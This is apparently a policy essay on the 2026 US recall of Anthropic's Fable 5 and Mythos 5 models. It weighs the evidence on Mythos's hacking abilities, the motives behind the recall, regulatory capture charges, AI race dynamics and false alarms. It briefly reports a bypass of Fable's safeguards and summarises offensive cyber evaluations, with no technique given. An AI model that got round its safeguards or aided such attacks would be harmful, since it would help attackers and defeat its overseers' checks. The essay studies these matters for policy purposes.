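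The government also intervened in a competitor's model release. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI had not planned this limit but agreed to it. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman told staff that this was not the company's "preferred" way to release a model and that he hoped to agree on a more sustainable approach. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

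### Whether the April claims were sound

Several security experts and commentators dismissed Anthropic's warnings as hype. If the critics were right, the recall would be a good example of an overstatement leading to a harsh measure, so the claims need checking.

Outsiders could check only some of Anthropic's claims in April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own technical account, that some were difficult to verify. Developers had repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them in April.

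One test used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Mythos Preview turned these flaws into working attacks 181 times, while Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

The claim about "thousands" of serious flaws had weaker support. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these to the rest and said they could not be certain of the result. But Anthropic sent the flaws it considered most severe for checking first, so the 198 were probably not a representative sample. The public announcement stated the number as fact, which mildly overstated Anthropic's certainty, even if the number was right.

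Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

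The most useful review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), appeared the day before the recall. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal based on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

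The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools.

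Sceptics relied most on a study by the security company AISLE, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which Fort reported that small, cheap models could recover much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE is a competitor, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the small models received detailed hints, including which parts of the code to examine. This made their task much easier than finding the flaws among millions of lines.

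Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was therefore sound, but its claim about finding them was somewhat stronger than the public evidence supported. The press also added some exaggeration. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic had presented the model as able to find thousands of critical flaws "in seconds", when the company had said the work took several weeks.

### Four explanations of the recall

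Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed the recall on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes LeCun alongside Adam Thierer, who agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) also describes a crisis of the company's own making.

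Anthropic's warnings help explain why officials took the bypass so seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, and Anthropic had said in April that an earlier model of this class was too dangerous to release without better safeguards. Anyone who believed this would worry about a way around Fable's safeguards. A report that another company's chatbot had found a few software flaws would probably not have reached the Treasury Secretary.

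But the warnings can't explain why the government acted so harshly in June. The same officials had heard them for two months and had responded with a voluntary scheme. They also didn't depend entirely on Anthropic's word, because the NSA had used Mythos to look for flaws in government software and the British institute had published its results. The White House then restricted GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had been ready to release without such limits. This suggests officials were reacting at least partly to what the models could do, although Anthropic's warnings may have made them more nervous about every new model.

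LeCun's charge also assumes that the fear was exaggerated. Vance was worried about AI-enabled attacks, and outside tests best support the part of Anthropic's claim about turning flaws into attacks. A more careful announcement that included the British results and left out the uncertain "thousands" would probably have alarmed him just as much. The warning contributed to the recall, but there is little sign that the exaggerated part made any difference.

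Amazon's report best explains the timing of the recall. It reached the government within three days of Fable's release, and the recall followed almost immediately. The report also explains what the government asked for, since Anthropic got the models back after blocking the technique. If Sacks's account is right, the report may explain the whole episode.

It does not explain the scope of the order very well. The order covered both Fable and Mythos 5, but a bypass of Fable's safeguards had little bearing on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted organisations. The order applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the technique just as easily. And if other models on sale could do the same things, as Anthropic found, removing Fable did little to protect anyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes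 that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.

That apparent double standard is the main reason to suspect a grudge. Hegseth celebrated the order by writing that every day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever". A week earlier, Trump had signed a memorandum telling security agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government uses of their products. Many observers thought it was aimed at Anthropic. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer says that the administration's priorities had "somewhat apparently shifted to first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Thierer thinks Anthropic invited regulation, so this is more persuasive from him than it would be from one of the company's allies.

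However, a government that wanted to destroy Anthropic had little reason to restore its models after 18 days. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's main investors, and it went to Bessent, who had helped to repair relations in April. The government's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 is also evidence against a grudge, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic was given an order and OpenAI a request, but this difference doesn't require any hostility, because Amodei had already refused a request before the order arrived, whereas OpenAI agreed to its request. The dispute may have made officials quicker to escalate and less willing to believe Anthropic's assurances, though the public evidence for this is circumstantial.

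The government also had no settled procedure for a case like this. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design even a voluntary scheme, and only ten of those days had passed. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was either. Anthropic said so, and after the recall it began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that only reproduces what other models can do would score low on the first criterion, and officials could have known that before acting.

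In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the outage on the lack of a standard process and proportionate remedies. Dean Ball, the main writer of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to take a job at OpenAI, which had its own reasons to want clearer rules. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more AI regulation than Thierer does, warned that replacing clear standards with improvised orders could make America lose its lead and still let dangerous technology through.

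The lack of a procedure explains why the government used a tool designed for foreign trade, and why it first demanded a perfect safeguard and then accepted an improved one. It doesn't explain why officials wanted to act at all, since they could also have done nothing. The administration was also partly responsible for the lack of a procedure. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order, and his own June order ruled out using the new scheme as a basis for mandatory approval.

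The evidence suggests that the Amazon report triggered the recall and that the lack of a procedure made the recall so crude. Better models and Anthropic's warnings had made officials ready to assume the models were dangerous, and the Pentagon dispute probably made them less patient. LeCun is right that the warnings mattered, but they had produced only a voluntary scheme until someone reported a specific fault and Amodei refused to withdraw the models.

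Public opinion played almost no part in the recall. A few officials acted on private briefings and a complaint from one company, using a power Congress had given them years earlier. A warning can lead to a harsh measure more directly this way than through public alarm, and calmer voters would not have prevented the recall.

### Was the recall heavy-handed?

The order fails the test of scope. It cited a rule about military and intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to all foreign nationals, even citizens of close allies. It didn't apply to Americans, who could have misused the model in the same way, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users.

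The recall's burden is harder to judge. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". In the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had reviewed the findings says the recall backfired because it took a useful tool from defenders.

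Christakis, however, accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the controls may have reflected a legitimate security concern. If the bypass had given criminals a new means of attack, 18 days without one product would have been a small burden. But the government never published evidence that it had. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Based on what is publicly known, the controls were too burdensome.

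The recall did worst on process. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, which gave it some chance to object. But their letter gave no details of the security concern, and the public saw it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, nobody had ever enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

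The legal basis was also doubtful. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who questions the model never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The department has treated cloud computing in general as a service outside these rules. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But under the rules, the mere possibility of extracting a technology has not usually counted as an export. Rozenshtein finds the authority more plausible, because some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to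 extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted that existing law covered it.

Members of Congress objected mainly to the process. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick demanding the legal basis for the controls and a date for restoring access. Other members saw an opportunity to take back control of AI policy, and the emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act followed in July. Even Anthropic, which had just asked for a power to block releases, said such a power should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and that the order met none of these standards.

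The recall did best on ease of reversal, since a second letter ended it after 18 days, without a vote or a court ruling. But the order had no expiry date, so its length depended on when officials were satisfied and what Anthropic was willing to promise. In his final letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

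## How overstated alarm can weaken regulation

The administration that recalled Anthropic's models had come to office promising to free AI companies from regulation. Some critics think alarm about AI helped make such promises popular. If they are right, people who overstate the danger may get weaker rules than if they had kept quiet. Opponents might organise against them, governments might speed up AI development to beat their rivals, or the public might stop listening.

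### The backlash of 2024 and 2025

In Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's debate, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes a recurring pattern in which activists frighten people, the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. Her two examples are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the EU's AI Act, said the bar had perhaps been "set too high", and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, complained in a report of onerous barriers for young technology companies. But the European Commission had proposed the Act two years before the best-known warnings. Much of it concerns ordinary uses such as hiring, so companies that find it burdensome may be objecting to rules unrelated to the risk of extinction.

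SB 1047 is a better example, because the group behind the extinction statement also co-sponsored the bill. Its liability provisions surprised academics and startup founders, who joined a coalition against the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it. The defeat was only partial, since Newsom signed a milder law a year later.

Weiss-Blatt also lists proposals that soon looked foolish. One would have banned open models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which would have included Meta's Llama 2. Another would have prohibited anything more capable than GPT-3. She goes too far when she writes that all these proposals claimed doom would follow if models passed the thresholds, since someone can want a cautious limit without predicting disaster beyond it. Still, developers passed the proposed limits without a catastrophe, which made it easier to dismiss the next proposal.

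The repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI is a more important test. Trump promised the repeal at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order. According to The Washington Times (2024), he also promised to stop people using AI to censor Americans' speech. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile show it far down a long lettered list of revoked orders.

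Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which gives its aims as "global AI dominance" and systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not mention extinction or the people who warn of it. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), criticizes "onerous and unnecessary government control". Even Adam Thierer gave another explanation at the time. In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (R Street Institute), he called the promised repeal a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, by decree.

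The investor Marc Andreessen is the clearest link between the warnings and the repeal. Fortune (2024) reports that he objected to government scrutiny of the most powerful models, the part of Biden's order closest to AI safety arguments. He feared that America would "hamstring" itself while China moved forward, and he and his business partner Ben Horowitz had discussed the Republican proposals with Trump at a dinner. The warnings probably gave such investors another reason to back Trump. But people who invest in AI companies have a financial reason to oppose such scrutiny whatever inspired it, and a president who cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on his first day was unlikely to keep this one. Industry interests and a change of government are enough to explain the repeal.

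Vice President Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 was more obviously a reaction to the warnings. Earlier summits in the series had focused on safety, a concern he dismissed as "hand-wringing", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a much-needed change that matched the chamber's goals. Vance was attacking the warnings, but business groups had their own reasons to support what he said. His position was also less fixed than it sounded, since a briefing about Mythos alarmed him fourteen months later.

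The administration's allies then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1, after objections from governors and child-safety campaigners. Most Republican senators therefore did not join any general revolt against AI regulation. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. California, New York and Illinois still enacted their laws on frontier models.

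Europe also moved towards lighter rules, though the Commission still had the same president. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products. It left the duties for the most powerful models in force. Worry about European competitiveness explains this choice better than a backlash against extinction warnings, which should have weakened those duties first because the warnings influenced them more than any other part of the Act.

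### Election spending by the industry

Since August 2025, opponents of AI rules have had a campaign fund called Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the network, like the administration, wants a federal framework in place of state laws. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026).

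The group hardly campaigned against AI panic. One of its first advertisements supported a Texas Republican and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". Its main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir. If its strategists had thought voters were tired of warnings about AI, they would presumably have campaigned on that.

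Bores lost his primary in June 2026 by about four points after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. This was probably the group's best-known success, but it is weak evidence of the group's power. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies. Brockman then withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

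NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for both networks in November:

| Network | What it wants | Spending | Backed candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state rules that its donors oppose. An analysis by the news site the Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Miller and colleagues also report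 that both largely withdrew from general elections. A committee close to Leading the Future did back Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, but she lost a seat that Republicans had expected to hold.

The money may still weaken regulation, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI rules need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few dozen friendly members could stop or dilute a bill. But the warnings are hard to blame for this spending. The industry would have had a reason to oppose the man who wrote a demanding AI law even if he had worried only about jobs.

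### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, in reply to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had written about the dangers of AI. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

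Sacks expanded the accusation in September 2026, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told their companies that they already had a duopoly and should stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel". If they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

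The argument has three premises:

1. Regulation would protect the leading companies from competitors.
2. Those companies warn of danger in order to get it.
3. The people who would enforce the rules have ties to the same companies.

Critics conclude that governments should discount the warnings and reject the rules.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, makes the fullest case for the claim about competitors. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the company's size, so a large company can afford it more easily than a startup. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, and the column points out that Amodei's essay does not mention liability. A useful test for any bill is whether it would shield approved companies from lawsuits, because that would be a valuable advantage for companies that could afford approval.

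But the state laws exempt smaller companies, including most startups, from their main duties. Lawfare notes that startups still dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden. They could be right if large customers expect every supplier to meet the same standards, or if investors worry about what will happen when a startup grows. The column names Meta as the competitor most at risk, which doesn't fit the argument about costs, since Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025. Meta has more to fear from a power to recall models, because it has released models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall those copies.

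Aviation shows that an agency's design matters. According to the column, the airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The board could keep competitors out because it decided which companies could fly which routes. In his June essay, Amodei proposed copying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tests whether aircraft are safe. Industry can influence that kind of agency too, but usually to make it more lenient. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

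The claim that the warnings are a commercial tactic is the weakest part of the charge. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that many people who give the same warnings have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

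The company heads also held these views before they had companies to protect. Amodei took part in a long written debate about the risk in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and said regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". These early statements are evidence of sincerity, but Altman's remark about regulation also shows how easily a sincere person can come to favour rules that help his own side.

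Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies discourage their own employees from discussing the risk in public, which would be unlikely if they were running a fear campaign. Albergotti (2025), who has covered the industry for years, writes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that the staff are sincere but thinks Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can manage. Sincerity therefore answers the accusation of fraud, but a company that believes its own warnings can still draft a law that suits it.

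There is better evidence that the people who would enforce the rules have ties to the companies. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall notes that the first three accounts to promote Jacob Coxon's resignation belonged to the heads of groups funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the Public First network's advocacy group.

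These ties don't prove a plot, since someone who fears AI might well invest in the company that promises to be careful and also pay for campaigns about the danger. But a regulator should not let a company choose its own examiner from among its investors' friends. Conflict-of-interest rules, several competing auditors, or government testers would each address that problem without giving up audits.

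Capture can also produce weak rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Leading the Future spent millions trying to replace state laws with a lighter federal one. That effort by leading investors and a company's president fits the definition of regulatory capture at least as well as Anthropic's campaign for audits does.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, makes almost the opposite accusation to Sacks's. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation. In 2023, he says, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and laws on these threatened profits. Talk of a distant catastrophe made the present harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they had built. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen quoted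 the extinction statement that September, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

That sequence does not show that the statement changed her mind. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation of the most powerful models, largely to protect European developers. The final Act kept its rules on hiring and policing and added duties for those models, so companies ended up with more rules despite the supposed distraction. Hoes and Gilardi also found in their experiments that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms.

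The charge weakens regulation even when it is wrong, because it gives people a reason to ignore a warning without examining it. According to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*, Vance told his audience in Paris that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The suspicion extends beyond Trump's supporters. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and critic of Trump, takes Coxon's warning seriously but still finds it convenient that rival company heads agreed on a set of rules within days of it.

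### Warnings that encourage a race

People who warn about advanced AI usually claim that the technology will be extremely powerful and that its makers may not be able to control it. A government that believed the first claim but doubted the second would have a reason to build the technology faster, before a rival does.

Telling leaders that AI will decide the balance of power can make them willing to accept more danger, unless the same warning also raises their estimate of the danger or of how bad a catastrophe would be. As a rough illustration, suppose a government values winning the AI race at 100 points, losing it at minus 100, and a catastrophe at minus 1,000. If going faster would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, it would gain 20 percent of the 200-point difference between winning and losing, or 40 points. Going faster is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than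 4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Now suppose an adviser persuades the government that AI will be twice as decisive, so that winning is worth 200 points and losing minus 200. The government would then accept an added risk of up to 8 percentage points.

Warnings have encouraged arms races before. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which helped start the American programme. Germany had largely given up trying to build one by 1942. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and demanded more missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. The missile gap is the closer match for overstated claims about AI, because those warnings exaggerated a rival's capability.

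Some of today's warnings appeal to rivalry between countries. A Decoder article compared Amodei's June essay, in which he called for mandatory testing, to a Cold War playbook. Public First supports both safety rules and export controls on advanced chips. Trump replaced the Biden order with one that made AI dominance national policy.

But governments wanted to lead in AI before these warnings were well known. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Fortune reports that experts were pressing Trump's first administration for a strategy to match other countries', and in 2019 he signed an order that made AI research a priority. Commercial competition would also have pushed companies to move fast.

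Many who now use the argument about China reject the safety warnings. In The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, the Oxford lecturer Keegan McBride calls the fears poorly supported and says rules based on them would help America's adversaries. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that alarm was "becoming a panic" and that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. These critics may have learned from the warnings how powerful AI could become, but they could also have learned it from the companies' sales pitches.

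Voters seem less moved by rivalry with China than politicians are. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found in September 2026 that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk from China. The argument about racing therefore probably has more influence in private briefings, where few people can question it, than in elections. Claims about decisive power have plausibly made governments less willing to slow down, but there is no good evidence that these claims started the race.

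### Crying wolf

In 2023, some people who took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously worried that they had persuaded political leaders too soon. Those leaders were staking their reputations on a danger that might be decades away. If 2028 arrived with useful products, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe, the earlier alarm would look silly, and leaders would be harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. The obvious reply was that AI would keep doing startling things in the meantime, so few people would conclude that there had been nothing to worry about, and progress since then has supported this reply.

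History gives little support to the related complaint that people have always expected new technologies to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a series of deaths, but these were fears of local harm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and overwhelmingly rejected it, but experts on AI have not reached a similar agreement about its dangers.

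The "millennium bug" is a more useful comparison. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that banks and power grids would fail when 1999 became 2000. Little went wrong, and many people remember the episode as a panic. It was not strictly a false alarm, because programmers had spent years repairing the software. But it is uncertain how much the repairs achieved, since countries that did much less also had few problems. When people do prevent a disaster, the warnings about it can look unfounded afterward.

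Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argues on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, that people are too afraid of giving false alarms. If losing a flock to a wolf is 100 times as bad as raising an alarm, and an alarm always saves the flock, then a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. As many as 99 false alarms would be worth it to stop one attack.

This is the shepherd's calculation, and the neighbours who have to run up the hill may disagree. If an attack would cost them only ten times as much as answering an alarm, they want silence below 10 percent. Taking the cost of one alarm as 1:

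| Chance of an attack | Shepherd's expected loss without a warning | Neighbours' expected loss without a warning | Who wants a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 | Nobody |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 | The shepherd |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | Both |

If the shepherd raises the alarm at a 5 percent chance of a wolf, the neighbours answer 20 alarms for every wolf. They lose 20 by responding and save 10, so they have good reason to stop coming, even though the shepherd has been honest and has calculated correctly. Similarly, in disputes about AI, someone who counts the loss of all future generations will want warnings at a much lower probability than a company that would bear most of the cost of a pause. An easier response narrows the gap, since neighbours who only have to look out of the window will tolerate more alarms.

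A false alarm also reduces trust in the shepherd. Suppose that each one lowers the chance that anyone will answer the next real attack by 1 percentage point, and that another attack is certain to come before trust recovers. Each false alarm then adds 1 percent of 100, or 1, to the shepherd's expected loss, and the chance of an attack at which warning becomes worthwhile rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If each false alarm lowers the chance of a response by 10 points, that threshold rises to 10 percent. How often people should warn therefore depends heavily on how much trust a false alarm destroys.

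The best measurements come from weather warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After controlling for other influences on casualties, they found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. Deaths are a better measure than what people tell interviewers, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the study could not fully control for.

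Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. In surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Respondents also believed warnings were more accurate than they were. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a system that sometimes gave false alarms. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when it included the probability of freezing.

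Weather warnings come often, and people find out within hours whether they were right. Warnings about AI catastrophe rarely come with a date, so people have fewer chances to lose or gain trust in them. Polls show little sign that public trust has collapsed, since the belief that AI could endanger humanity was about as common in October 2026 as in 2023.

Officials may dismiss predictions before their dates arrive. According to Albergotti, Sacks's view in October 2025 was that the predictions of extinction and mass unemployment had been wrong and that AI was improving gradually in a healthy market. Most of those predictions had not reached their dates, so it was too early to call them false. Grace proposes scoring people's forecasts over time, which would help only with dated claims.

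Some of the newest warnings include dates. Amodei has warned about a takeover of the internet, and the AI Futures Project about automated researchers, both by the end of 2027. If neither happens by then, their opponents will probably remember the dates but not the qualifications that came with them.

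## The case for warning governments early and plainly

People who see a danger coming, and who know that opponents will remember a wrong date, might prefer to say nothing until the evidence improves. The argument against waiting is that governments need the time:

1. Advanced AI is likely enough to cause serious harm that governments should prepare for it.
2. Governments make law slowly.
3. Rules that officials prepare before a disaster are better than rules they write just after one.
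4. Officials can't prepare for a danger that nobody has told them about.
5. Therefore people who know of a danger should tell officials early and in plain words.

### Objections to the argument

Governments can justify cheap preparations without a precise probability of an AI catastrophe, which critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can give. Suppose ten companies each spend $560,000 a year complying with a disclosure law, roughly the highest estimate for New York's original bill, for a total of $5.6 million. If the law's only benefit were to prevent incidents that do $1 billion of damage, it would have to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.56 percentage points to be worth the money. Someone with no opinion about extinction can accept that reasoning, though a sceptic might doubt that published safety plans prevent anything. A pause would cost far more, so its supporters have to show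 that a catastrophe is much more likely or would be much worse.

Amodei's June 2026 essay describes legislators as very slow to act. The European Union, for example, took more than five years to get from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce the duties for the most powerful models. Frightened governments can move much faster, as the Commerce Department did when it recalled Anthropic's models. But in an emergency they skip slow steps such as hearing objections and setting up appeals, so they need to take those steps beforehand.

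It is harder to show that early rules are better. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic ran into this with its own voluntary rules. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its list much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

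Disasters don't always lead to harsh rules either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about insecure computer systems since at least 1976, yet the incident led to hardly any regulation. A court gave Morris probation, a fine and community service, and the weaknesses remained as the internet grew into a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to show that a chance to make a technology safe can pass.

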